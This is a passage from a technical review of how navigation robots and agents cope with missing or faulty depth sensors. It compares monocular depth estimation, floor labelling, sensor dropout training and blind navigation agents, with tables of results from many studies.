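Estimating depth lowered success by only 0.7 points, or about four episodes, which could easily be chance. Estimating position as well lowered it by another 2.9 points. The routes became less efficient with each change.

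The loss was small even though the distances were inaccurate. With the fixed scale, the median image had an average depth error of 26%, enough to move a wall from 3 m to 2.2 or 3.8 m. Correcting the scale of every image with the true depth would have reduced that error to 3%. The agent tolerated the wrong scale because a uniform error preserves directions, the order of near and far objects, and the gaps between them. Feng and colleagues' agent tolerated random errors in its waypoint distances for a similar reason, losing under 3 points.

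The test is also lenient, since an episode counts as a success if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal. Even with perfect geometry, the agent failed three quarters of the time, so most of its failures had causes other than depth errors. The same depth errors could cause more failures on a task that needs precise steering. Kojima and Deng's hand-coded agent almost always failed with estimated depth in the larger houses, but it also used that depth to locate itself.

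Computing time would matter on a real robot too. VGGT takes 178 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card. The network that checks its matches takes another 179, and mapping and planning take 86. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 22 cm in those 443 milliseconds.

A fixed scale may not suit a long drive. *Seeing to Drive on a Single Board* (2026) found that the scale of relative depth networks' output changed from frame to frame, so its robot recalculates it for every frame from the camera's height. When the researchers replayed a recorded drive, the robot's planner stopped on 37% of frames with the network's depth and on 83% with depth from a RealSense stereo camera. Fewer stops do not prove that the network's depth was better, because a planner that misses obstacles also stops less often.

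### Estimated depth against lidar

On some robots, a camera with estimated depth has matched or beaten lidar, mostly for reasons other than accurate distances. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) used a policy that steered by a flat lidar scan to teach one that used estimated depth. On the real robot, the camera version succeeded in 80% of 30 runs and the lidar version in 37%. The lidar measured only a single horizontal plane, while the cameras also saw obstacles above and below it. The estimated distances still had scale errors, especially far away, even after the researchers fine-tuned the depth model for their setting.

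Off-road results are also mixed. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) reports that a single camera succeeded as often as lidar in real-world runs. In simulation, one camera version reached a goal 20 m away in 93% of runs, compared with 67% and 63% for two lidar versions. The difference may have little to do with the sensors, because the researchers traced some lidar failures to a filter in the processing software. In the hardest simulated terrain, with a goal 30 m away, the camera version's success rate fell to 10%.

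These experiments show that a camera can be a good alternative when designers build the system around it. Depth estimated from a camera has different errors from lidar, so the results don't tell us how a robot trained with lidar would cope if it suddenly received estimated depth instead.

### Marking the floor instead of measuring distance

A robot may not need the distance to every surface if it can tell where the floor is clear. Goetting, Singh and Loquercio (2024) tested this in *End-to-End Navigation with Vision-Language Models* with VLMnav, a system that searches simulated homes for objects such as a sofa. At each step, the system works out how far the robot could travel in each direction, draws the possible moves as numbered arrows on the colour image, and prompts Google's Gemini Flash model to choose one.

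The standard version finds clear floor with a depth sensor. One alternative replaced the sensor with ZoeDepth, a 2023 model that estimates depth from a single camera image. Another used the neural network Segformer to label floor pixels directly, and multiplied a pixel count by a constant to estimate how far the floor extended.

| How the system finds clear floor | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor | 50.4% | 0.210 |
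| Floor labels from colour | 47.2% | 0.183 |
| Depth estimated from colour | 39.1% | 0.161 |
| No check for obstacles | 33.2% | 0.136 |

Labelling the floor lowered the score by 3.2 points, and estimating depth lowered it by 11.3. The system in the last row also lacks the part that favours unexplored areas, so the gap between that row and the others does not reflect the value of detecting obstacles alone.

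Floor labels work because the distance to a patch of level floor can be calculated from the camera's height and viewing angle. If the camera is at height h and sees the patch at an angle α below the horizontal, the patch is h / tan α away. For a camera 1.5 m up, a patch 25° below the horizontal is 3.2 m away and one 10° below is 8.5 m away. Errors from tilt grow with distance. If the robot tips by 1°, the nearer estimate changes by about 15 cm and the farther one by almost a metre. VLMnav's constant is a cruder version of the same idea, but the system also shortens every arrow to two thirds of the estimated clear distance, so the robot still stops short of the obstacle if the estimate is less than 50% too long.

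The simulator let the robot slide along obstacles after touching them, so the test provides little evidence about avoiding collisions. Without sliding, success fell from 50.4% to 12.9% even with the depth sensor, and Goetting and colleagues did not test either RGB version under that condition. ZoeDepth is also several generations old, and a current model might close much of the gap.

Floor labels also have weaknesses. The floor behind a glass door looks as clear as the floor in front of it, and a ramp or a step breaks the assumption that the ground is level.

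### Training colour features to carry depth

A network can also learn to infer positions from colour without producing a depth image. *UNITAS* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms. Its network divides each colour image into patches and attaches a code to each patch for its position in three dimensions. If depth is available, the network calculates the position from the measured distance and the camera's calibration.

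Without depth, the network has only the direction of each image patch. It places 64 candidate points along that line of sight, from 0.1 to 2.0 m away, and weights each one using the patch's appearance. The position code is the weighted average over all 64. During training, wherever reliable depth exists, the network learns to make this average match the code calculated from the real distance, so the robot can later work without depth.

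Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of position code in 10,030 simulated episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the camera position, lighting, background and other conditions. The first row of the table gives results for a separately trained network without position codes.

| Source of 3D positions | Camera moved | Image noise | New background | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
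| None | 66.73% | 84.13% | 92.19% | 81.35% |
| Inferred from colour | 83.74% | 93.38% | 84.20% | 84.43% |
| True depth | 84.37% | 93.88% | 85.13% | 84.68% |

Performance fell by 0.25 points when inferred positions replaced true depth, far less than the 35 to 52 points that Rasool and colleagues' unprepared robot arms lost when their depth images went blank. But the network without any 3D positions was only 3.3 points worse than the one with true depth, so these tasks left little room for a large drop. The position codes helped most when the camera had moved, but the network without them did better against new backgrounds.

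Navigation would be a harder test. The arms work within 2 m, and each camera's position relative to the robot is known exactly. Sixty-four points spread over 2 m are 3 cm apart, but over 10 m they would be 16 cm apart. A mobile robot also has to rely on a position estimate that may drift. The method would still suit a robot with a depth camera that sometimes fails, because the camera could provide training data while it works.

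### Filling gaps from a grey image

When only part of a depth image is missing, a colour or grey image of the same scene may show what is in the gaps. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a monocular depth model, Depth Anything 3 Small, to supply distances only where a robot's depth camera fails. In principle, the robot could also use the surviving measurements to correct the scale of the model's estimate, which a robot with no depth measurements cannot do.

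Sawant and colleagues combined the two images inside a network instead. Their drone uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then reconstructs an image from the code. One branch processes the depth image and another the grey image. A shared layer merges them into a code z of 64 numbers, and a decoder D turns the code back into a depth image. The network learned from simulated indoor flights by minimising two losses added together:

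L = ‖D(z) − I‖² + λ × MMD(p(z), N(0, 1))

The left-hand term is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original depth image I, averaged over the training images. The network receives I with patches missing but has to reproduce it whole, so it can reduce this term by using the grey image to fill the gaps. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how much the distribution of the codes, p(z), differs from a standard bell curve in each of the 64 dimensions. Including it in the loss keeps the codes evenly spread, which the researchers expect to help with unfamiliar scenes. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

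The training images, which measured 224 × 224 pixels, were damaged in two ways. In one, every depth image lost 25% to 50% of its area, usually close to 50%, to squares 50 to 100 pixels wide. In the other, half of the images stayed intact and the rest lost 20% to 50% to squares 100 pixels wide. Training on the mixture with intact images gave more accurate reconstructions at every level of damage. With half the depth image missing, the mean squared error was 0.0080, compared with 0.0107 for training without intact images.

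A steering policy then learned by reinforcement learning, using the code together with the drone's motion and the direction and distance to the goal. Some of its training flights also had half the depth image covered by patches. The grey image always stayed clean. The comparison system, DCE-RL, uses depth alone, also compressed to 64 numbers, and trained only on intact depth images. The table gives success rates:

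| Obstacles in the room | Intact depth, DCE-RL | Intact depth, cross-modal | Half missing, DCE-RL | Half missing, cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 91.05% | 0.28% | 86.02% |
| 5 | 94.00% | 85.30% | 0.14% | 78.25% |
| 10 | 91.02% | 78.10% | 0.04% | 68.10% |
| 15 | 85.79% | 71.51% | 0.04% | 43.20% |
| 20 | 74.84% | 66.93% | 0.00% | 32.79% |

The difference with damaged depth is very large, but it doesn't measure how much the grey image contributed. DCE-RL had no grey image, but it also had not been trained on damaged depth images. In the top row's flights, the room had no obstacles and the drone knew where the goal was, so it hardly needed to see anything. DCE-RL still ran out of time in 72% of those flights and crashed in 27%, so the missing patches must have misled it.

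A fair test of the grey image would be to train a depth-only network on the same damaged images. It could fill many gaps from the surrounding depth pixels, and would at least learn not to treat a damaged patch as an obstacle. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the grey image.

With intact depth, the cross-modal system did 8 to 14 points worse than DCE-RL in every room. Sawant and colleagues attribute this to packing two images into the same 64 numbers, although training on damaged images may also have contributed. The system was also less robust with more obstacles. When half the depth was missing, it retained 94% of its success rate in the empty room but only 49% among 20 obstacles, where it crashed in 61% of flights.

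The researchers then flew a real drone seven times through a 28 m corridor with five or six large panels in the way. They turned off the infrared projector on its D455 depth camera, so the camera relied on natural texture. On average, 25% to 30% of the depth pixels were bad, with a peak of 61%. The drone reached the goal, 24 m ahead, on every flight, in 19 to 23 seconds. These seven flights show that the policy works outside simulation with moderately damaged depth, but without a comparison system they cannot show whether it needed the grey image.

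### Darkness, glare and blank walls

All of these methods need a usable picture. In the dark, a camera records mostly noise, and in glare the overexposed pixels contain no detail. A camera-based backup is therefore most useful when the range sensor fails for a reason that doesn't affect ordinary images, such as a dark surface that absorbs a lidar beam in a well-lit room.

Some conditions disable both the range sensor and the camera. Darkness stops a passive stereo camera as well as a colour camera, though a lidar or an infrared projector emits its own light. Low sun can blind the colour camera and wash out a projected infrared pattern at once. Mud may cover both lenses, and a camera-only car has no range sensor to fall back on.

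Blank walls are a problem for cameras even in perfect light. They leave holes in a stereo depth image exactly where the grey image is also uniform. A robot cannot measure time to contact with a wall that fills its view, because no edge or mark grows as the robot approaches. A monocular depth model may misjudge the distance to the wall even if it recognises the wall as flat, or it may get both the distance and the shape wrong. All 11 models tested by Jiang, Luo and colleagues failed on an image of a large white wall, and they estimated its shape incorrectly. Floor labels work better because the line where the wall meets the floor shows where to stop, but the robot loses sight of that line when it gets close.

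Few navigation tests degrade both the camera image and the distance readings at once. Sawant and colleagues kept the greyscale image clean in all their simulated flights, and Zhao and colleagues used ordinary simulated colour images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did degrade both, and low light hurt their RGB-D agent only when its depth was also noisy.

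## Does training with missing sensors make an agent robust?

Training with missing sensors usually makes an agent much better at coping when a sensor fails. In one set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents that had practised without some of their images succeeded in about 81% of attempts after losing one image, compared with about 19% for agents with the same kind of network but no such practice. The training works only if the remaining sensors provide enough information for the task. It often lowers performance when every sensor works, and it can teach an agent to take more risks.

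### How sensor dropout works

Sensor dropout repeats four steps throughout training:

1. Draw at random which sensors to keep.
2. Blank the others, by replacing their readings with a constant or by leaving them out of the network's input.
3. Mark them as missing, if the network has an input for that.
4. Let the policy act on what is left, and update it as usual.

The constant that replaces a missing sensor's reading matters, because a zero can look like a real reading. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), which trains a controller for a fusion experiment, first rescales every sensor so that its average reading is zero. Setting a missing sensor to zero then gives the controller that sensor's average value instead of an extreme one.

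The length of each gap matters too. Randomly choosing which sensors to drop at every frame imitates a loose cable, while choosing once per episode imitates a broken sensor. Reinforcement learning also limits when the mask can change, because many algorithms compare an action's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the agent took it. If the mask changes in between, the probability changes even when the policy hasn't. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) therefore uses the same mask for collecting data and for updating, which allowed a much higher dropout rate. That method drops parts of the network rather than whole sensors, but the same reasoning applies.

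In effect, the policy learns to do well on average over all the subsets of sensors:

J(θ) = Σ p(c) × J(θ, c)

Here J(θ, c) is the average reward of a policy with parameters θ when only the sensors in subset c are on, and p(c) is the probability of drawing that subset. M sensors have 2^M − 1 non-empty subsets. With three sensors there are seven subsets, so if all are equally likely, the agent trains with all its sensors on only one time in seven.

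### How often should a sensor drop out?

A small example shows why dropout can reduce performance with working sensors. Suppose a robot estimates how far an obstacle is from its usual distance, which typically varies by 1 m. It has a perfect range sensor and a camera whose estimates are typically off by 0.5 m, and it adds the two with fixed weights:

estimate = w × range reading + v × camera estimate

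A missing range reading arrives as 0, with nothing to mark it as missing. While the range sensor works, any weight on the camera only adds error. When it fails, the camera is all the robot has, and a small v makes the estimate too small. If the range sensor drops out with probability p, the weights with the lowest average squared error are

v = p / (p + 0.25) and w = 1 − v

| Drop probability | Typical error, range sensor on | Typical error, range sensor off |
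|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 m | 1.00 m |
| 10% | 0.14 m | 0.73 m |
| 50% | 0.33 m | 0.47 m |
| 90% | 0.39 m | 0.45 m |

In this example, a mask that indicates whether the range sensor is on removes the trade-off. The robot can switch between two sets of weights, so its error is 0 m with the sensor on and 0.45 m with it off, at any drop probability between 0% and 100%. A real network must divide limited capacity and training time among the subsets of sensors, so some of the trade-off can remain even with a mask.

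The clearest measurement of the trade-off between robustness to missing inputs and performance with all inputs comes from outside robotics. *AffectVerse* (2026), a system that recognises emotions from recordings, was trained with and without randomly dropping inputs. Without dropout, it scored 5.12 points lower when inputs were missing than when all were present. A drop probability of 15% reduced that gap by 63%, to about 1.9 points, but lowered the score with all inputs present by 0.57 points. At 30%, the gap shrank to 0.66 points, but the score with all inputs present was 1.95 points lower than without dropout.

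Other systems don't follow this pattern. *PULSE* (2026), a dataset of human movement recorded with several kinds of sensor, reports a test in which 30% dropout had no significant effect on the score with all sensors present. *SLA* (2026) trained a robot-arm model with its proprioception dropped at different rates. Average success was 38.1% with no dropout, 79.2% at a rate of 25%, 53.9% at 50%, 61.9% at 75% and 56.7% at 100%. Dropout improved success at every rate, apparently by stopping the model from replaying memorised movements instead of responding to the scene. The uneven results above 25% have no obvious explanation, so designers probably have to find a good rate by experiment.

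### Losing a whole sensor

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, applied sensor dropout to a simulated racing car. The car had a camera, a laser scanner, and a set of physical measurements such as its speed and its position on the track. Each of the seven subsets was equally likely during training. To keep the total signal at a similar level, the network multiplied the remaining features by

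α = number of features from all sensors / number of features from working sensors

The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so when it dropped out, the network multiplied the rest by about 8.3.

After training with missing sensors, the car could drive even after losing both its camera and its laser, whereas without that training it drove badly once it lost its camera. This was easier than it sounds because the track had no obstacles or other cars, and the remaining measurements included the car's distance from the centre line.

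Liu and colleagues also added noise to the sensors, which cut the score of the policy trained with dropout by 9.8% and that of a comparison system by 51.7%. But the comparison system used three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose between them, so combining the sensors in one network may account for as much of the gap as dropout does.

*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect better by training the same network with and without dropout. The simulated robot arms received a colour image and a depth image from each of two viewpoints. The network turned each image into one token, and a transformer combined whichever tokens were present. Small sensors, such as joint encoders, shared a single token, and a mask marked the missing ones.

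The table shows average success rates after the robot lost one of its four images, next to those of a standard agent with all four:

| Task | Standard agent, all images | One image lost, no dropout in training | One image lost, dropout in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| Pick up a household object | 83% | 18% | 79% |
| Stack cubes | 96% | 15% | 82% |
| Open a drawer | 81% | 19% | 79% |
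| Open a door | 76% | 28% | 77% |

Agents trained with dropout kept about 70–80% of their normal performance when only one image was left. Agents that learned to reconstruct the missing images did worse, averaging 68% after losing one image. Replacing the transformer with a simpler network, while keeping the dropout and the masks, made success rates much lower.

Peri and colleagues used robots whose sensors overlapped a lot, with two kinds of image from each of two viewpoints. They also assumed that the robot knows which sensor has failed. Their method increased training time from 13 to 20 hours for picking up a cube and from 25 to 32 hours for stacking.

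A real off-road robot trained with missing sensors still collided more often without lidar. *MAMMOTH* (Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram, 2026) trained a policy on colour images, thermal images, lidar and speed, dropping the thermal images 20% of the time and each of the other inputs half the time. Switching off the lidar raised collisions from 0.7 to 1.2 per minute by day, and from 0.8 to 0.9 at night. The colour camera and speed reading stayed on in the tests with and without lidar, so it is hard to say which input made up for the lidar, but thermal images probably helped at night.

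Each of these tests lasted 12 minutes, so 1.2 collisions per minute means only about 14 collisions, and the small difference at night could be chance. When the colour camera was the only sensor left, the rate rose to 1.5 by day and 1.7 at night. Kotian and colleagues did not test a version trained without dropout, so we can't tell how much of the robot's ability to cope comes from training with dropout.

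Training with dropout can prepare an agent for a missing sensor, but it can't restore information that no remaining sensor provides. Memmel and colleagues' odometry model, trained on a random mix of inputs, did only about as well without depth as a model built on colour alone. In Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's tests of dropout-trained image networks, losing lidar likewise reduced performance much more when the cameras had also failed.

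### Avoiding a jolt when a sensor cuts out

A policy can work with every subset of sensors and still react badly at the moment one of them fails. If it steers slightly left with the camera and sharply right without it, a brief interruption makes the car swerve. Liu and colleagues added a second loss to discourage this:

L = λ × Σ (a(c) − a(best))²

Here a(c) is the action the policy chooses with subset c, and a(best) is its action with the subset that currently has the highest expected reward. The sum runs over a batch of recorded situations, and λ sets the weight of this loss relative to the main one.

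How much dropout and the added loss helped depended on the learning algorithm. With one algorithm, dropout alone reduced the variance of the steering commands across sensor subsets from 0.118 to 0.082, and the added loss reduced it to 0.014. With another, dropout alone reduced it from 0.333 to 0.030, and the added loss made almost no further difference. The loss only trains the agent to choose similar actions whichever subset it uses, so it can't help if even the best subset leads to a poor action.

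Training with sensor interruptions can be enough to prevent a fall. In *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025), a four-legged robot uses its own depth camera and a second, remote one. A policy trained without losing the remote signal relied on it too much and failed when the signal cut out as the robot was going down a step, while a policy trained with random disconnections adapted and kept going.

### More successes and more crashes

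Training on corrupted readings is a related method, but the policy often has no mask to tell it which readings are bad. Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, tested it in a simulated 10 × 10 m maze. Inside a randomly placed square zone, strong noise of up to 5 m corrupted the robot's 20 lidar readings. They trained policies with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TD3, either without noise or with a 3 × 3 m zone:

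| Algorithm | Zone in training | Success with no zone | Success with a 7 × 7 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 83.0% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 3 × 3 m | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| TD3 | None | 87.2% | 51.4% |
| TD3 | 3 × 3 m | 69.6% | Below 51.4% |

Training with noise helped PPO in the large zone but made it 15 points worse when the lidar worked. The same training made TD3 worse in every test. TD3 trained without noise did almost as well in the large zone as PPO trained with it, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the training.

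Training with noise also changed how the PPO policy failed, which the success rates don't show. Over 100 episodes with the large zone, the policy trained without noise reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times, often because it stopped inside the zone. The policy trained with noise reached the goal 49 times, crashed 51 times and never ran out of time.

The reward explains why. Reaching the goal earned +1 and a crash −1, but an episode that ran out of time also cost 1 in total, through a small penalty at each step. Stopping was therefore as bad as crashing, and any chance of success made it worth driving blind. If a crash cost C instead, and q is the chance of reaching the goal blind, driving on would pay only when

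q > (C − 1) / (C + 1)

This ignores the small penalties along the way. With C = 3, the robot should continue only if its chance of success is above 50%, and with C = 9, only if it is above 80%. A designer could therefore use the crash penalty to make a policy more cautious, though Wisniewski and colleagues did not test this.

In their camera tests, where the image went black inside the zone, training with a 3 × 3 m zone did less harm, lowering success with a working camera by 0.6 points for PPO and 6.4 for TD3. This may be because a black image is easy to recognise as a fault, while a noisy scan can look like a real one, which fits the mask example above. The camera task also had a fixed goal, which may also have contributed. PPO policies trained with larger blackout zones could not reach the goal even with a working camera and no obstacles.

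### Remedies for bad depth in NavTrust

In the NavTrust benchmark, Jiang and colleagues compared several remedies on one agent, ETPNav, which had kept only 62% of its success rate under depth faults on R2R. The simplest, data augmentation, adds faults to the training images, either changing the fault with every frame or keeping it the same for a whole episode. A weighted version shows the agent its worst faults more often, and a stronger version raises their severity.

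In distillation, a student model learns to match the actions and internal features of a teacher already trained on faulty images, while the student's own input is corrupted. Adapters are small modules inserted into the existing image networks, whose original weights stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues combined adapters with a rule that gives less weight to camera views with unusual signals.

The first four columns of figures give success rates under each depth fault, compared with 65% for the original agent with clean inputs. The last two give average retention under depth and colour faults.

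| Remedy | Noise | Missing data | Multipath | Quantization | Depth retention | Colour retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, per frame | 33% | 51% | 31% | 59% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Augmentation, per episode | 59% | 25% | 43% | 61% | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Augmentation, weighted | 38% | 32% | 56% | 63% | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Augmentation, stronger | 42% | 29% | 62% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Distillation | 42% | 66% | 61% | 52% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
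| Adapters | 55% | 54% | 62% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.33 |

Adapters gave the best average and the most even results for depth, but with colour faults, success fell to between 14% and 30%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the adapters and the colour network. Using adapters only for depth might avoid the problem, but they don't report trying this.

Distillation worked best overall, although it was weaker than per-episode augmentation against noise (42% versus 59%). Per-episode augmentation did worst on missing data, even though the agent had trained with that fault. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a constant fault suits ETPNav because the agent builds its map over a whole episode, and changing faults make the map unstable. That explanation fits the results for noise and multipath but not for missing data, where changing the fault every frame doubled the success rate. Each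 combination has only one score, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

The retention figures compare each treated agent with the original agent's clean score, not its own. With missing data, the distilled agent scored 66%, slightly above the original agent with perfect depth, so the extra training may have improved its navigation in general. Clean scores for the treated agents would show how much of the gain is robustness and whether any remedy worsens performance when the sensors work.

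### When random dropout fails

The strongest evidence against random dropout comes from a real two-armed robot. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada and colleagues trained a policy on camera images, a written instruction and the currents in the robot's motors. Their method uses the network's attention weights to estimate how much the policy depends on each input, then drops the one it depends on most, with a probability that rises to 60% during training and returns to zero before the end. An extra term in the loss rewards spreading attention evenly.

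They compared this with ordinary training and with dropping an input at random, on six tasks such as closing a zipper and folding a towel:

| Training | All inputs working | Cameras cutting out |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The right-hand column shows results when all three cameras went blank at a random 10% of the policy's planning steps. The policy trained with random dropout failed on most tasks even when every input worked. At the end of training, it still gave 95% of its attention to vision, compared with 37% for the policy trained with targeted dropout.

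The difference between 4 and 14 successes is too large to attribute to the choice of trials, but one bad training run could explain it. Random dropout also lacked the extra term in the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing the right input to drop caused the improvement. With working cameras, targeted dropout failed all five attempts to close the zipper, while ordinary training succeeded three times.

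Peri and colleagues got good results with random dropout, probably in part because their robots' sensors overlapped. When Shikada and colleagues dropped vision, they removed all three cameras at once, and motor currents can't show where a zipper is, so practice without vision teaches the policy little about grasping it. Peri and colleagues' agents could also practise by trial and error in simulation, while Shikada and colleagues' two-armed robot had only 100 demonstrations for each task.

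### Robust because it ignores the sensor

Training with faults can also make a policy robust by teaching it to ignore the sensor. Rasool and colleagues trained three policies to pick up a cube using depth images with holes, and two of them mostly learned to ignore depth. The third, which used the MoGe-2 image encoder, still lost about 18 points when depth went blank, but having depth gave it no detectable benefit either. The holes covered only about a sixth of the wrist camera's image.

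The validity mask was a large part of the problem. Marking even a small fraction of pixels as invalid made the policies rely less on depth. Filling each hole from the nearest valid pixel and marking it as valid restored most of the benefit of depth. The mask in the earlier example, which removed the trade-off, was much easier to learn from because it switched a whole sensor on or off, while these masks marked a new random pattern of small blocks in every frame.

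Filling holes is reasonable when they are small and scattered, as they were here. It would be riskier for a robot facing a glass door, where the nearest valid pixels may show the corridor behind the glass.

### Faults that were not in the training

Robustness to one fault does not guarantee robustness to another. Rasool and colleagues trained policies on perfect depth, and adding noise at 20 times the real camera's level during testing changed the policies' success by about a point at most. But when the depth data had holes instead, performance fell, sometimes below that of a policy with no depth at all.

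A more severe version of a fault seen in training seems easier to handle. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) describes a walking robot that faced more missing and false depth points than it had in training. Its success rate did not drop and sometimes rose slightly, possibly because it walked more cautiously on uncertain ground. With its upper front camera off, it still managed most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles, which it needed that camera to see. Sawant and colleagues' drone, trained with square patches missing from its depth image, also coped with the irregular gaps in a real camera's depth images in a handful of flights.

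NavTrust doesn't test whether robustness carries over to faults not seen in training, because its remedies were trained on the same kinds of fault that the benchmark then applied. A simple addition would be to leave one fault out of training and then test on it. The low scores for missing data after per-episode augmentation suggest that an agent needs testing even on the faults it was trained on.

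## Can a robot keep going on touch and memory alone?

Some robots can keep going without a camera or range sensor, as long as they move slowly, notice when they hit something and know roughly where they are. In simulation, agents that sensed only their own motion reached 95% of their goals in unfamiliar buildings. Real walking robots have climbed stairs and found their way around obstacles they could not see. But touch gives no warning before contact, so it helps little at a gap or a high platform, and a fast vehicle could not safely rely on it.

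### Reaching a goal blind

Savva and colleagues' blind Habitat agent reached only 35% of its goals in the Matterport3D buildings. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues raised this to 95.1% on the same test episodes in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023). They trained their agent for about 2 billion steps instead of 75 million, and gave it 2,000 actions per episode instead of 500. The agent received the goal's coordinates, its own exact position and heading, and its previous action, but no images, distance readings or touch signals.

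The agent found walls by bumping into them. If it tries to step forward 0.25 m and moves less than that, it has probably hit something. The agent learned to make this inference without being instructed to. Wijmans and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect collisions from the 3,072 numbers in the agent's memory. The classifier was right 98% of the time, and 96% of the time when it used only ten of those numbers. The agent spent most of each episode near a wall, following it until it found a way around.

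Without memory, the agent almost never reached its goal. One reason is that detecting a collision takes two position readings, to show that a step fell short. The agent's performance kept improving as its memory grew to about 1,000 steps, during which it travelled 89 m on average.

This test shortened the memory of an agent trained with full memory, so it resembles removing a sensor after training. Agents trained with a short memory from the start did better than the agent whose memory was cut to the same length, so part of the drop occurred because that agent hadn't trained with a short memory. But even an agent trained with a 256-step memory, the longest the researchers could train, did not match the one with full memory.

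### Transplanting the memory

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues had a blind agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, and they sent it on the same journey.

The second agent scored 0.850 SPL, compared with 0.629 for the first. That difference overstates the value of the memory, partly because the test left out journeys the first agent had failed. Excluding those journeys would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 0.66. A fairer comparison is with a second agent trained in the same way but given an empty memory. The agent with the transplanted memory scored 0.13 SPL higher than that one, and its success rate was 4 percentage points higher. A memory taken from an untrained network that had been led along the same route gave no benefit.

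The blind agent had learned to store something like a map in its memory, though not an accurate one. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it was more than a list of moves to replay. The second agent also cut out the first agent's detours and crossed floor that the first had never visited. Another network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The area shared by the drawn and true plans averaged 32.5% of their combined area, against 12.5% for a memory from an untrained network.

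The same floor-plan test gave no clear evidence of a map in agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. If so, an agent that loses its depth camera halfway through a journey may have no map in memory to navigate by.

### What success rates leave out

The blind agent was as good as one with a depth camera on success rate alone. The table compares it with a depth agent from an earlier study and with a "bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits. This version was also given the direction to turn, left or right, at each wall.

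| Agent | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, learned | 95.1% | 0.629 |
| Bug algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 0.460 |
| Depth camera, learned | 94.0% | 0.830 |

The 1.1-point difference in success between the two learned agents is within the margin of error, but the blind agent took longer routes. Its average score on successful journeys was about 0.66, which corresponds to a path roughly 1.5 times the shortest length, compared with about 1.1 times for the depth agent.

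If a benchmark measures only success and allows plenty of steps, its results may therefore not show that an agent has lost its range sensor or never used it. SPL reflects the longer routes but not the collisions. A real robot that navigated like the blind agent would hit the furniture repeatedly, so a useful benchmark would also count collisions.

The blind agent also depended on perfect knowledge of its own position. Wijmans and colleagues did not test it with imprecise motors or position errors. These problems would make collisions harder to infer and cause the remembered map to drift.

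### Weighing terrain seen against terrain felt

A walking robot has more information to use, because its legs measure the ground at every step. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller that combines this leg sensing, called proprioception, with a terrain map built from lidar or depth cameras. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, reads the map's height at 52 points around each foot.

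A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next, combines the map readings, the proprioception and its memory into a provisional summary b′. A second step decides how much of the map to let through:

α = σ(g(b′))

b = f(b′) + α × e

Here e stands for the features extracted from the map, f and g are small networks, and σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1. The result b is the robot's working estimate of the terrain. When α is close to 1, the map features pass through almost unchanged, and when it is close to 0, the estimate depends on f(b′), which can draw on touch information from the legs. Each feature has its own α, so the controller can use part of the map and ignore the rest.

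The controller learned these weights by imitating a teacher policy that had perfect terrain information, while the controller's map was noisy. The map had ordinary noise in 60% of training episodes, large offsets in 30%, and so much noise that it was useless in 10%. The controller also had to reconstruct the true terrain, which encouraged it to correct the map using touch.

Miki and colleagues tested this with obstacles that produce misleading range-sensor readings. A foam block looked solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When its foot sank in, the controller lowered its estimate of the terrain's height and kept the correction after the foot left the block. The robot approached a clear acrylic block as if the floor were flat, then raised its estimate and changed its gait after touching the block. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first of two stairs, adjusted its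 steps and climbed both stairs. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

Walking by touch alone is slower and more limited. The researchers compared their controller with an earlier one built without range sensing. The earlier controller walked at 0.6 m/s on flat ground, half the speed of the new one, and began to fail at steps 20 cm high, while the new one reliably climbed 30.5 cm steps. The controllers also differ in other ways, so the difference in sensing may not fully explain these gaps.

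### Invisible obstacles and pits

Miki and colleagues' controller decides only how to place the feet, so a robot blocked by a glass wall also needs a way to choose another route. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to do this by hiding half of the obstacles and pits from the robot's map. The policy receives a map 3 m across, as well as joint positions, joint torques, recent accelerations and other measurements of the body. It sends speed commands to a separate walking controller.

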